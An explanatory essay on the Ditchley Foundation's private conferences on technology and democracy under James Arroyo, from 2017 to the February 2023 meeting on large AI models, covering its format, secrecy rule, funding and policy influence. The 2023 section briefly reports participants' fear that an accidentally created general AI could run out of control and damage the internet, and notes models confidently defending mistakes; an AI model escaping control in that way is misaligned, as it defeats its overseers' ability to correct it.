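# The Ditchley Foundation's programme on technology, democracy and the state under James Arroyo

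## What Ditchley is and how its conferences work

The Ditchley Foundation is a British charity that holds private conferences on public policy at Ditchley Park, a 300-year-old country house in Oxfordshire. Sir David Wills, a philanthropist who owned the estate, set it up in 1958. According to the foundation's *Our Governance*, painful memories of the Second World War and worry about the Cold War led Wills to support the alliance between the United States and Europe by bringing decision makers and experts together. Winston Churchill had spent weekends at the house during the war and used it for early negotiations over Lend-Lease, the scheme under which the United States supplied Britain. The first conference took place in April 1962. American and Canadian sister foundations, founded in 1964 and 1981, recruit participants in their own countries, and a German branch opened in June 2023.

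Most of the foundation's directors have been former British diplomats. In *Ditchley Debates*, a 2012 magazine feature, Sir John Holmes attributed this to their experience and contacts abroad, and saw no reason why directors should not come from other backgrounds. James Arroyo, who succeeded Holmes in September 2016, also came from the Foreign Office, but from an unusual part of it. His last post there, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *James Arroyo OBE*, was director for data, responsible for adapting the ministry to the digital age. Before that he had been its director for Europe and served in France and the Near East. Ditchley staff have since credited him with bringing technology companies into the Foreign Office, including Palantir, an American data-analysis firm. They trace the foundation's connections in Silicon Valley to that background.

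Ditchley had held conferences on technology before Arroyo arrived. Its public list of past conferences includes meetings on the regulation of cyberspace in 1998, e-commerce in 2000, the internet in 2007 and cyber security in 2011. Arroyo tied the subject to the condition of democracy. A 2017 conference on machine learning addressed how to make technology serve "the open society". In 2019, a conference under the heading of renewing democratic societies reviewed the previous two and a half years of meetings, roughly Arroyo's time in charge.

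The founding articles set out the aim of education for the common benefit of British subjects and American citizens. The trustees restate the aim in the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024*, saying that Ditchley should help to keep the world peaceful, free and orderly by renewing democratic societies, their governments and the alliances between them. They sort the year's work under four themes: geopolitics, education and democracy, technology and democracy, and climate and energy. Six of the ten conferences that year fell under geopolitics, and two dealt specifically with AI. Culture Summit's *James Arroyo*, an undated biography, lists the four programmes as geopolitical competition, defence, democracy and climate, with no separate one for technology.

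AI conferences make up a small part of Ditchley's long and varied calendar, but the trustees write that AI came up in almost every discussion they held that year. That fits Arroyo's view of alliances. In a radio interview excerpted in the foundation's *Ditchley Director James Arroyo is interviewed on Forum Radio* (2026), he expected allies to care less about coordinating votes at the United Nations and more about the question "what do we build together?" and which supply chains they share. If alliances work like that, discussion at a conference on defence or trade will soon turn to computer chips.

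In February 2022, two Ditchley staff members described how the foundation operates to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister in charge of digital policy. Tang publishes transcripts of official meetings, and this one is on SayIt. The staff said that Ditchley is not a think tank and does not really produce reports. They said it has a "loosely bounded community of about 10,000 people" and tries to have an effect by helping those people think and act and by nudging ideas along. They also described a shift towards something like political campaigning. Conferences of 30 to 40 people continued, but groups of eight to ten were now meeting almost every day, with new people constantly passing through them.

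Ditchley's staff gave these figures when inviting a minister to take part. The trustees counted around 100 sessions besides the conferences in 2023–24, or about two a week. That is still a lot for a small charity, and most of these sessions have less of a public record than the conferences do. People call Ditchley a think tank anyway. Sir Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, calls it an "influential think tank" in a memoir passage that the foundation reproduced in *Sir Tim Berners-Lee writes about Ditchley in his new memoir* (2025).

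### One conference from start to finish

The conference of 25 and 26 January 2024, on how democratic states can best use AI, makes a good example because the foundation has put much of its paperwork online.

Preparation for the conference began in the autumn of 2023 with the terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2023). The six-page paper sets out the background and lists questions for three working groups. It also takes some positions, including that complete reliance on the United States for advanced AI is "not necessarily a good outcome for democratic states". Everyone who came may have agreed, but because the paper took this position before the discussion started, a guest who thought American AI was adequate for Britain would have had to begin by disputing the premise.

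Guests attend by invitation only. A programme committee of politicians, diplomats, academics and others meets three times a year to discuss conference subjects, and its members also help to pick chairs and suggest names, according to the foundation's *Programme Committee*. The staff have been developing software to help find the best mix of people for a discussion. Guests take part in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employer or government. They volunteer their time, and Ditchley provides board and lodging at residential events.

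The Ditchley Foundation's timetable, *Transforming democracy* (2024), starts on the Thursday with lunch and then an 80-minute technical briefing. Speakers, some on video from the Americas, explained what AI could do then and what it might do in two years. The organisers wanted "a shared level of technical understanding" before the debate began, which was sensible because the participants included both people who build the models and people who have only read about them. Two plenary sessions followed in the library, on the kind of society to aim for and on the relation between citizen and state. Each began with opening remarks from the speakers, after which anyone could join in by raising a nameplate. The sessions ended at half past seven for drinks and dinner.

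On Friday morning the participants split into three working groups. One discussed the state as "protector and police officer", another the state as framer of the economy and innovation, and the third the democratic state. The groups met for two sessions totalling two hours and forty minutes. The timetable lists no video link for these sessions, so the remote speakers apparently missed the discussions in which the groups worked out what to say.

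After lunch everyone came back to the library. The chair and the rapporteur (the person who reports on the discussion) of each group had about half an hour to present the main points "as they see them", and the other members added comments. Then a rapporteur for the whole conference gave an overview, including open questions, points of disagreement and any recommendations. Arroyo made closing remarks and the conference ended at five o'clock. Half an hour later, panellists briefed an invited online audience from the wider Ditchley community and took its questions. More than 600 people attended such briefings over the year. The guests in the house had a black-tie dinner and left on Saturday morning.

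The formal sessions last about nine hours in total. The Ditchley Foundation's event page, *Transforming democracy* (2024), condenses them into one paragraph. The chairs and rapporteurs of the groups, then the conference rapporteur, and then whoever writes the public summary each decide what to leave out, so much of the discussion is lost.

### The Ditchley Rule and the written record

Under the Ditchley Rule, participants may use the substance of what they hear at a conference, but they may never tell anyone who was not there who said it. The rule covers conversations at dinner and on the stairs as well as the formal sessions, and it also applies to the foundation's own account of the conference. According to the January 2024 timetable, nobody would record the discussions.

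The Ditchley Foundation (2016) once described the rule as "like Chatham House but fiercer". The Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank, also lets people use what they hear, but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant. Ditchley's wording seems stricter about private conversation and, if anything, milder about attendance, since it protects who said something but has no clause about who was in the room. Some people say publicly that they attended. Berners-Lee describes a library where bookshelves hid cameras and a big screen showed a digest of the discussion as it happened, and compares it to something a Bond villain would build. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, agreed to let the foundation name them in its account of a 2016 meeting. The foundation's programme for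 a 2019 conference on military intervention lists the chairman and rapporteur.

Such a rule lets participants speak more freely. A minister can question whether a policy has failed without being named in the newspapers, and a company scientist can admit that nobody fully understands the product. Holmes argued that busy people need time away from their work to discuss hard problems frankly, and that Ditchley succeeds by informing the thinking of those who change policy.

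For most of the conferences relevant here, outside readers are limited to two kinds of document. The terms of reference are good evidence of what the organisers thought worth asking and what they took for granted, but not of how anyone answered. The director's note, the longer form of summary, follows the conference. It gives the director's personal impressions and does not bind any participant.

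The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), a note on a conference about large AI models, lists proposals under the heading "not consensus but arising in the discussion". Within the list, "some argued" one thing while "other scientists were more sanguine", and the reader can't tell how many people held each view. Anonymity made these remarks possible, but it also removes most of what a reader would use to judge them, such as whether the speaker was an engineer with a reputation to lose or an investor with shares to sell.

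Claims of agreement need even more care. The Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the summary of a later conference, reports "near-unanimous agreement" that AI would be transformative. That is probably a fair account of the mood, but outsiders cannot ask the dissenters for their reasons, and the organisers had chosen everyone present. Near-unanimity among security officials and technology leaders at an AI conference is weak evidence of what officials in general believe, and weaker still as evidence about AI. A director's note is best read as a report by one well-placed listener. It can establish that an idea was circulating among influential people at a certain date, but not how many of them held it or whether any government acted on it.

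### Who pays, and who objects

Ditchley relies mainly on the Wills family's money. Catherine Wills, the founder's daughter, left it about £75 million, which is why Open Charities' *The Ditchley Foundation* lists an income of £76.7 million for the year to March 2024. The year before, the foundation received £1.6 million and spent £3.6 million, and it was drawing on its investments faster than the trustees thought sustainable. In the year to March 2025, it received £6.4 million and spent £4.6 million.

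Donations came to £1.047 million in 2023–24, a little under a quarter of that year's spending. The donors include Microsoft, Deutsche Bank, General Motors, the MacArthur Foundation, the Lumina Foundation and several dozen individuals. The trustees list them alphabetically without amounts, so the size of Microsoft's gift is unknown. Deutsche Bank covered the costs of the German branch.

Microsoft's inclusion is awkward because it sells AI and was OpenAI's main corporate backer when Ditchley held its 2023 conference on the technology. Arroyo has also had outside interests. His Culture Summit biography lists him as an adviser to the asset manager Pictet, an adviser on AI and data to the consultancy Brunswick Group, and a mentor to a few technology start-ups. The trustees insist that the foundation is "not bound by the interests of any government, political party or company". But its fundraising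 page, *Philanthropic, corporate and institutional support*, describes supporters as "intellectual and financial partners", which is slightly at odds with that claim.

There is no public sign that a donor has dictated a conclusion, and the endowment is probably a better safeguard against that than any statement of principle. The trustees want a portfolio of £70 million and intend to draw no more than 3 per cent of it a year. That would provide up to £2.1 million, about two thirds of running costs of £3.2 million. Ditchley could survive the loss of a corporate sponsor, but the trustees' plan to expand the programme depends on donations from partners.

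Ditchley's closed format drew its sharpest public criticism over a meeting about Brexit. In February 2023, two weeks before the conference on large AI models, politicians from both main British parties met at Ditchley with diplomats, defence experts and heads of businesses and banks to discuss how to make Brexit work better. The Observer got hold of documents from the meeting, and The Irish Times ran the Observer's report as *Secret British cross-party summit held to confront failings of Brexit* (2023). According to the Jersey Evening Post, Downing Street said the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had not known about the meeting in advance. The meeting does not appear in the foundation's list of past conferences.

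Lord Frost, who had negotiated Britain's exit agreement, called the gathering further evidence that much of the political and business establishment wanted to unravel it. He complained about the secrecy and also about the guest list, saying in remarks carried by the Jersey Evening Post that people responsible for Theresa May's failed deal were there while he and the others who had delivered Brexit were not. That was not quite fair, because the guests included several Brexit supporters, among them the former Conservative leader Michael Howard and the former Labour MP Gisela Stuart, as Katy Balls noted in *What's behind the secret Brexit summit?*. In The New World's *Die-hards with a vengeance*, a journalist who had taken part made fun of the "breathless" coverage and accused the critics of fighting to stop others from repairing the damage.

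The journalist has a point about the secrecy. Politicians from rival parties often talk in private, and discussing a failing policy is not a plot. Frost's complaint about selection is harder to dismiss, because a private meeting gets much of its influence from the rank of its guests, and the host picks them. Publishing the guest list would have quickly settled most of that argument, and the Ditchley Rule, as the foundation words it, does not forbid doing so.

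## Technology and democratic competitiveness: the conferences of 2017 to 2022

The computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt chaired Ditchley's first AI conference under Arroyo in December 2017. Griniute summarised it in *Ditchley in Context* for the foundation's website while an undergraduate at Oxford. The participants were very uncertain about what AI would do but had little doubt that it would be one of the main influences on human societies. They thought it might become a defining capability of state power, so that population and territory would matter less. They also expected small countries to struggle because they have smaller markets and less data. These predictions don't fit together well, because a large population is still an advantage if AI depends on data that people generate.

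The group worried about "AI nationalism", in which each state guards its own technology and data. Sharing open data internationally might prevent that and speed up research, but it would further reduce privacy. Participants also discussed a digital Geneva convention to limit the use of AI in war. On jobs, they expected short-term hardship and eventual gains, but did not rule out a more drastic upheaval. In February 2019, Arroyo chaired a follow-up on machine learning and genetic engineering, where most of the discussion was about healthcare and embryo selection.

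In April 2019 the Ditchley Foundation brought together politicians, writers and technologists to look back over its recent conferences on renewing democracy. It wanted options for both left and right, and for both sides of the Brexit argument. Its advance outline listed eight questions, on subjects from China to ageing populations. One was "How do we rewrite democracy in code?", explained only by a further question about how to take account of ever more pervasive technology. The organisers could have meant online voting, rules built into software, or a democracy that copes better with computers.

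The conference on trust in leaders, experts and institutions, held that December, reached more definite conclusions. The organisers chose two chairs for their different perspectives: Raaheela Ahmed, a school board member from Maryland, and Lord Evans, a former head of MI5. According to the Ditchley Foundation's note, participants thought it rational to withhold trust from people who don't deserve it, and saw a "crisis of lies" behind the crisis of trust. They thought it was too late to restore lost trust, and that democracies had to create new kinds of trust while technology was changing how democracies worked.

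Most of the proposals for technology companies concerned how posts spread to more people. Platforms could show where content came from, whether humans or bots had shared it, and what assumptions lay behind a recommendation. The slogan was "freedom of speech does not equal freedom of reach". Under this approach, nobody has to rule on what is true. The participants had considered three British watchdogs for that job and rejected them all. But somebody still has to decide whose reach to limit, and a platform that does so quietly has a lot of power over political debate.

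The participants also compared three sets of values: digital authoritarianism in China, an American approach that put national security ahead of privacy, and the European Union's rights-based data protection. They expected the system that best exported its values and default settings to determine the character of the future. Two months later, participants at another conference discussed how a country like Britain could have any influence on the outcome.

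### Makers and takers: February 2020

Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer and a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, chaired the conference of 20 to 22 February 2020. The guests included Vint Cerf of Google, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols; Matt Warman, then Britain's digital minister; an Extinction Rebellion campaigner; and an official from the Trades Union Congress. Ditchley published their names with the director's note but did not disclose who said what.

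At the conference covered in the Ditchley Foundation's *Technology, society and the state* (2020), someone remarked that it might be one of the last technology conferences whose participants could remember life before the digital world. Some took that as a last chance to decide which values to protect. Others replied that values had always depended on context and had never existed in a pure form. Arroyo sided mostly with the second group, arguing that nobody can separate technology from values, so it is better to study how each shapes the other. Participants described the industry's practices as products of a time and place, chiefly the United States around 2000 and China after 2008, and of an absence of rules. If that is right, different rules could have produced different practices and still could. Elsewhere, however, the note describes technology as "a neutral (dual-use) tool" that people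 can use for good or ill, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that values are built into it.

The main argument was about national ambition. The American companies Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft were together worth $4 trillion. Britain ranked third in the world in technology, according to the note, but had no digital company close to that scale. One participant compared Britain to "an agrarian economy commenting on the industrial revolution in another country", though others disputed this.

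The case for Britain becoming "a technology-maker not a technology taker" was that technology is central to modern power, and that a few companies and the people who control them hold most of it. A country can influence how technology behaves only through such companies, so on this argument a country without any must lobby other governments, even over conditions in its own society. The proposed response was for Britain to build on its strengths in AI and neuroscience, protect young companies from early buyouts and train more computer scientists.

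Critics of this view replied that national rivalry was badly suited to solving shared problems such as disease, inequality and climate change, and that AI's success should be judged by progress on those problems. They argued that if every country built its own technology under its own rules, countries would share little and everyone would be poorer. They wanted global norms, or at least regional ones. Some also called liberal economic values a front for a system that was killing the planet.

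The two positions are partly compatible, since a country with strong companies would also have more weight in negotiating norms. The case for making technology is weak where it assumes that a government can steer the companies it hosts. The same note describes power moving from governments to corporate leaders, and the United States, which had all four giants, was not clearly an exception. A British Google would bring jobs and tax revenue, but the government would still need the knowledge and the will to regulate it.

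Participants agreed that government could not keep up with the pace of technology and should write flexible, general rules instead of trying. Even general rules require a deep understanding of the technology, however, and participants considered government's lack of technical knowledge a major obstacle. They cited Britain's financial and fertility regulators as models, and argued that clear rules can speed up innovation by giving companies and customers certainty.

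The British state was also divided. The Treasury preferred to let the market choose winners, while security officials were listing technologies they wanted to keep in national ownership. Some participants pointed out that California's celebrated risk-taking had relied on federal support.

Discussion of data kept returning to National Health Service (NHS) records, which could be very valuable to researchers in aggregate. Participants thought a lack of rules was holding back the use of these records. They also doubted that informed consent, the usual safeguard, works. People can hardly opt out of data collection, and consumers often can't know what they are agreeing to. Inference makes this worse, because a company with enough other people's records can work out facts that someone never disclosed, and the concept of personal data starts to lose its meaning. In clinical trials, consent forms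 had become complicated to protect companies and did little to improve patients' understanding.

The proposed remedy was a new social contract in which citizens become partners in the use of their data. Participants wanted individuals to have more control and the digital world to be more "forgiving", so that old choices would not affect every application for a loan or insurance. They also asked whether Britain should reconsider identity systems, about a decade after its identity card scheme failed. These proposals do not fully solve the consent problem, because a partnership that nobody can realistically leave needs some other source of legitimacy, such as a law that parliament has debated. The note has little detail on that.

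Perhaps for this reason, one participant said that the discussion felt like the early days of a constitutional convention, and the group wondered whether to hold a real one to reconsider the institutions and principles of government for the digital world. The note lists the idea under "Ideas but not consensus" and raises the difficulty of finding delegates whom the public would accept, which a group of invited executives, investors and peers was not in a position to resolve.

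### Techno-democracy and the need for speed

When Ditchley returned to the subject on 24 and 25 February 2022, the organisers reckoned that the pandemic had brought about perhaps ten years of digital adoption in 18 months. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on the first day of the conference.

The terms of reference in the Ditchley Foundation's *Techno-Democracy* (2022) started from China's "techno-authoritarianism". The organisers asked whether democracies needed to build their own model, techno-democracy, in response, or whether one would simply emerge. They also asked what changes this model would require to liberal democracy and market capitalism, and which rights must be protected "at all costs".

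The organisers saw early, nine months before ChatGPT was released, what language models might do to office work. The paper discusses foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Gopher, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In some applications their output was already close to that of humans, but produced at the scale and speed of a computer. The organisers thought that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft might spread such models across the whole economy. They asked how long employers would go on paying large numbers of people white-collar salaries to summarise text or check contracts, and where the next generation of senior staff would come from if companies automated junior work and kept the savings as profit.

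The programme emphasised speed. One working group discussed how to accelerate AI, another how to accelerate biotechnology, and a third which safeguards to develop "at speed in parallel". None had the task of considering whether some technologies should be introduced more slowly. But a plenary session and a fourth group, which met at midnight British time, widened the comparison with China by considering what the West could learn from experiments and failures in Asian democracies.

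Participants were more worried than the programme suggested. The first theme in the Ditchley Foundation's debrief is that the largest risk comes from the technology people have created. Participants said that governments and industries are set up for steady change, and that exponential change produces problems nobody recognises until they arrive. One speaker gave a "powerful warning" that authoritarian states might handle this better, because they can restrain divisive speech and capital. Others asked whether an all-powerful state was the greater danger.

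Participants distinguished between "normative speed", apparently the normal pace of government, and "crisis speed", and said that democracies lack structures for this. One suggestion was a digitally enforced "injunction", or pause, during a crisis, perhaps with big technology companies playing that role across borders. The debrief doesn't specify what would stop, who would order the pause or who could end it. Democracies have emergency powers, usually with time limits and some review by courts or parliaments, but a company that halted activity in several countries at once would escape most of those checks. In a more modest example from the United States, pilot projects were using AI to help citizens contribute to policy.

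A month later, on 29 and 30 March, Ditchley held a conference called Data in Democracies, part of a running programme on how democratic countries could share data. In the SayIt transcript, staff had told Taiwan's Audrey Tang that the programme covered health data, trusted access and digital public infrastructure, and that they hoped to include Asian partners as well as the United States, the EU and Britain. Tang gave the example of a developer in Tainan who, in early 2020, made a map showing which pharmacies had masks. When South Korea published its own pharmacy data in a compatible form a month later, the developer's software soon worked in Seoul, although the developer spoke no Korean. Tang attributed this to open standards, flexible procurement and the urgency of a pandemic, of which governments can arrange only the first two in advance.

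### Two lectures on the state

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its functions, also came up in Ditchley's annual lectures, which are public speeches by named people. Ditchley's choice of speaker shows what interested the foundation but doesn't commit it to the speaker's conclusions.

Michael Gove, then a senior cabinet minister, argued in *The Privilege of Service* (June 2020) for bold reform of government and the civil service, with more diverse recruits and radical devolution. He compared the task with Franklin Roosevelt's reforms in the 1930s and complained that government too often treats innovation as "a mischief rather than a model".

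That November a small group at Ditchley revisited the previous year's conference on trust. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Reviewing trust in leaders, experts and institutions*, the group asked whether trust was really the issue, or whether people meant something else, such as capacity, competence or delivery.

In *After Ukraine, What Lessons Now for Western Leadership?*, Tony Blair (2022) told his audience in July 2022 that "It's all about delivery", in democracies and elsewhere. He said honesty and transparency were important, but not more so than delivery. Participants at the trust conference took almost the opposite view and blamed lies first, although they too complained of politicians who promise too much and achieve too little. Most of the lecture was about Russia and China. In its domestic part, Blair called the technology revolution the only way to improve public services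 while cutting their cost, and said that it should disrupt how government works. He spoke of technology in general, not of AI, and said little about what a disrupted ministry would do differently.

### Peter Thiel and Hermann Hauser

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Arroyo hosted a public conversation between the technology investors Peter Thiel and Hermann Hauser. Thiel had chaired a Ditchley conference on the future of the West in March 2017. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, and Arroyo had helped to bring Palantir into the Foreign Office. Hauser co-founded Acorn Computers in Cambridge, from which the chip designer Arm emerged. The Ditchley Foundation's summary of the event, *Technology and Democracy* (2022), attributes views to each of them by name, which makes it easier to assess than a director's note.

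Thiel argued that technological progress had stagnated for fifty years outside computers and the internet. Medicine, aerospace and engineering had advanced slowly, leaving aside the response to the pandemic. He thought this was partly because discoveries had become harder to make in some fields, but he also blamed growing Western caution and over-regulation. He wanted societies to accept more risk and concentrate on repairing harm rather than preventing it. Hauser agreed that society and the state were too slow to adopt promising technologies, such as quantum computing and biomedicine, and both wanted more nuclear power.

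Thiel's advice works well for mistakes that someone can notice and reverse. It is much less attractive for an engineered virus, and Thiel accepted that fear of nuclear power, biomedicine and AI had some justification. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of mistake a technology will produce.

Hauser was more concerned with technological sovereignty, a country's ability to obtain critical technologies without depending on one foreign supplier. He proposed three tests:

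1. Does the country have all the critical technologies itself?
2. If not, can it get them from several countries?
3. If it has to rely on a monopoly, does it have guaranteed, unlimited access?

A country that cannot answer yes to any of these is dependent. Hauser thought only the United States, China and the EU were big and advanced enough to aim for self-sufficiency, and that Brexit had worsened Britain's delusions about standing alone. Britain lacked the capability in semiconductors, 5G and energy, and the money and markets to develop it.

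So Britain fails the test of self-sufficiency, and its position on the other tests depends on the technology. It imports gas from a reasonable spread of countries, including Norway, the United States and Qatar. For 5G equipment it has Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, a narrower choice since the government decided in 2020 to remove China's Huawei from the network. Taiwan makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. With so few suppliers, the only test Britain could pass for these chips is guaranteed access, and it has no guarantee. Good relations with Taiwan and the Netherlands make supply likely, but they would not keep a Taiwanese factory running during a war. AI models raise a similar problem, because a government that buys from three American companies still relies on one country. Later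 Ditchley conferences took up this problem.

The tests are so strict that the United States would also fail the first one today, because it needs Taiwan's factories and ASML's machines. The tests are more useful for finding where a country is exposed than for dividing the world into sovereign and dependent states.

Thiel and Hauser disagreed most sharply about China, to which the United States had just restricted exports of advanced semiconductors. Thiel thought the restrictions long overdue and wanted the West to do everything possible to slow China's progress towards parity. Hauser replied that money and talent decide technological races, that China was ahead on both, and that it would win in semiconductors and AI in the long run. Export controls, he argued, might only push it to become self-sufficient. His own tests support this last point, since a country that has just lost access to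 a foreign monopoly has a strong reason to build the technology at home.

Thiel answered that China was moving from authoritarian to totalitarian rule, and that state sponsorship might suit industrial-scale technologies but not those where small, independent teams have the advantage. This distinction matters for AI, which needs both inventive teams and enormous factories. Even if Hauser was right about the long run, export controls could still be worthwhile if they delayed China by a few years and the West used that time well. Thiel, who thought the West's engine of progress was broken, had some reason to doubt that it would.

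They also differed over democracy. Hauser wanted leaders to rely on scientific models and test scenarios before deciding, and he cited Brexit as a case where slogans had beaten reasonably good economics. Thiel objected that this was technocratic rather than democratic, but conceded that it had advantages. A model can estimate the economic cost of leaving the EU, but not how large a cost voters should be willing to accept.

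## The February 2023 conference on large AI models and Arroyo's case against a pause

Ditchley held its conference on foundation models on 23 and 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's public release. The terms of reference mention Galactica, a science model that Meta released in mid-November 2022, but not ChatGPT, so the organisers probably chose the topic before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT. By the time of the conference, Google and Meta were rushing to release rivals. In his director's note, Arroyo described alarm at what might follow, mixed with "regretful jealousy" that others had not moved earlier, and called governments "clearly utterly unprepared".

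Before the conference, the organisers set out three views of the technology. The first was that the models only imitate what people have written. The second was that people also think largely by trying old answers in new situations, so the models could be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The third was that it was too early to tell, because nobody understands human intelligence well enough to compare the models with it. The organisers worried about models that fail, for example by repeating prejudices in their training data, but they seemed even more interested in what would happen if the models worked as promised. They asked the working group on jobs whether people would use the machines to do better work or would "pocket the time saving" and hand in something good enough.

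### Grown rather than written

The conference began with demonstrations. In one, an AI system telephoned elderly people in South Korea to ask how they were. The service, from the Korean internet company Naver, combined speech recognition and a synthetic voice with medical data and records of its earlier calls, so it could ask, "Are you still suffering with your stomach pain, Mrs Kwan?" Many listeners found this uncanny although nothing had gone wrong, probably because the system remembered so much. They heard that Koreans accepted the service, but Arroyo did not record whether Mrs Kwan knew she was talking to an AI system.

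Someone described large language models as "grown rather than written", and much of the discussion followed from that. A programmer writes the instructions in ordinary software, so an auditor can in principle find the lines that led a program to refuse a loan. A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, which training gradually changes until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can read the finished set as a list of rules. Some of the resulting abilities and weaknesses had surprised the developers.

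For this reason, Arroyo wrote, alignment (whether an AI does what the person who started it intended) was "a deep and fundamental problem". Developers can't look up what a model will do in an untried situation. Models would go on making unexpected mistakes and defending them with great confidence. Ordinary auditing also fails because there is no readable code to scrutinise and debug. Participants suggested auditing the company, the model and the particular application instead.

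A mind can be safe even if nobody can see how it works. Airlines trust pilots without inspecting their brains because pilots have long records and resemble other pilots. A new model has no record, and it may have abilities that the last one lacked and its makers did not plan, so good test results are weaker evidence about it than about a pilot. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of what happens inside models, but as of late 2026 their methods for aligning and monitoring models are still imperfect.

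### What the participants disagreed about

Some participants thought that slowing down was the only responsible course, because the institutions that might enforce safety rules were blocked, weak, uninformed or not yet created, and nobody could regulate the technology at its current speed. Others replied that a slowdown would not happen, since private companies were developing the models for the market and each had a reason to continue as long as its rivals did. Arroyo wrote that "no one really expected" a slowdown.

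That is a forecast, and it does not show that slowing down would be wrong. The participants were also partly predicting their own behaviour, because Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all had staff at the conference. If everyone treats restraint as impossible, no company has much reason to find out what its competitors would agree to. Katja Grace had challenged this sort of fatalism two months earlier in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which discusses the usual objections, including that delay is futile and that persuading enough people is "absurdly ambitious".

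Some participants brought the same fatalism to the argument over open models. If the capability had already escaped, they said, the answer was to spread it by giving every country, company and individual a personal open-source AI agent, which would provide some leverage against the big companies. Cheap models that anyone could adapt might also help poorer countries to leapfrog. Opponents thought openness was itself the danger and wanted fewer actors and tighter access. On the second day of the conference Meta announced LLaMA, a model meant for approved researchers, and about a week later someone leaked it online. The leak strengthened the case for treating such models as already escaped, but it did not justify releasing the next, more powerful ones, since nobody can recall a model after publishing it.

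Some participants wanted to adapt existing laws to each use of the models. Copyright law could apply if a model merely aggregates existing content, while the company could be liable for falsehoods if the output is a new product. Others thought existing regulation wholly inadequate for a technology with so many uses, and feared that the EU's draft AI Act had the same weakness. Participants agreed that no fixed, definitive law was possible. Both sides have since got some of what they wanted. The EU added specific duties for general-purpose models to its Act, and courts in several countries have been applying existing copyright law to these models.

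The participants repeatedly debated how soon AGI might arrive. Some thought it might be as little as zero to three years away. They feared that someone might create it, or a step towards it, by accident, and that it might then run out of control and damage much of the internet. They could point to exponential improvement and to abilities that nobody had planned. Other scientists were "more sanguine", which could mean they expected AGI much later or feared it less. Sceptics could point to the models' surprising limitations. The participants also debated whether the models could produce new knowledge or only recombine what people already knew.

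### Recommendations, gaps and forecasts

The boldest proposal was for government-controlled laboratories to do the "most edgy" AI work. This addressed the fear of accidental AGI, but governments would have had to take over research that, by Arroyo's account, the private sector was 99 per cent responsible for and officials barely understood. Participants looked to CERN, Los Alamos and biosafety rules as precedents. They disagreed about whether the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, was a good model.

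Other proposals required less of the state. One was an early law obliging companies to disclose what they knew about safety. Another was to make developers liable for the models they deploy, which would give them a reason to run checks that no outsider could run as well. Participants also asked whether governments should secure clusters of tens of thousands of advanced chips and train "sovereign" models that reflect national values. They did not think Britain could win an AI race, however, and preferred that it use its talent as leverage in a multilateral effort. The two ideas are compatible if the chips are for understanding and testing models, but less so if they are for catching up with Californian companies. Another suggestion was a human right to a human decision.

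Arroyo ended with questions that the conference had neglected: poorer countries, security and geopolitics, the environmental cost of AI, and models that control robots or drones. He also listed whether to slow development, which participants had presumably raised but not worked through. The guest list explains some of the gaps. Of the 41 people named, the only one listed under a developing country was a South African doctoral student at Oxford. Nobody came from China. Nobody represented a trade union, although a third of the working-group programme was about jobs and Ditchley had invited a union official in 2020. OpenAI, whose product everyone was talking about, was also absent.

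The forecasts about models' abilities have held up well. Participants heard that models then performed like average students in most exams and would "very shortly" be outstanding. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. By late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This settles much of the argument about new knowledge, because a proof nobody had before is new even if it uses only known steps. Participants also expected language models to operate other software in chains of automation, which is roughly what AI agents do now. These agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

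Their predictions about work were less accurate. They expected the first job losses to come in lower-skilled work, such as writing boilerplate text, which is often outsourced to developing countries. Some of that has happened, but AI now also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, whose programmers are among the best paid in the world. The shortest forecasts for AGI, at three years, were too early, since no machine could do everything a person can by February 2026. But anyone who thought the question could wait for decades looks more mistaken. The fear of losing control has reached the top of government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" on 30 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

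### The guests and British AI policy

Ditchley published the participants' names, but the Ditchley Rule bars attributing any of the views above to a particular participant. They included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture; and the investors Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford. Dame Angela McLean, listed as chief scientific adviser, attended from government, along with a director from the new science and technology department and two people from the Cabinet Office. Labour's lead on AI policy also attended.

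Several of the guests soon helped shape British policy. In June 2023 the government made Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Clifford represented Rishi Sunak in preparing the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at the time of the conference, became an adviser in the science department and helped set up the institute. Clark stayed at Anthropic, which agreed, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share its models with the taskforce for safety research.

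The timing suggests that the conference may have influenced the taskforce, but the officials at Ditchley could just as easily have arrived with the ideas behind it. The government announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023, seventeen days after the conference, where guests had asked for better public expertise and national capability in large AI models. Governments rarely conceive and clear a policy that quickly, and an independent review calling for much more public computing power had come out the week before the announcement, after months of work.

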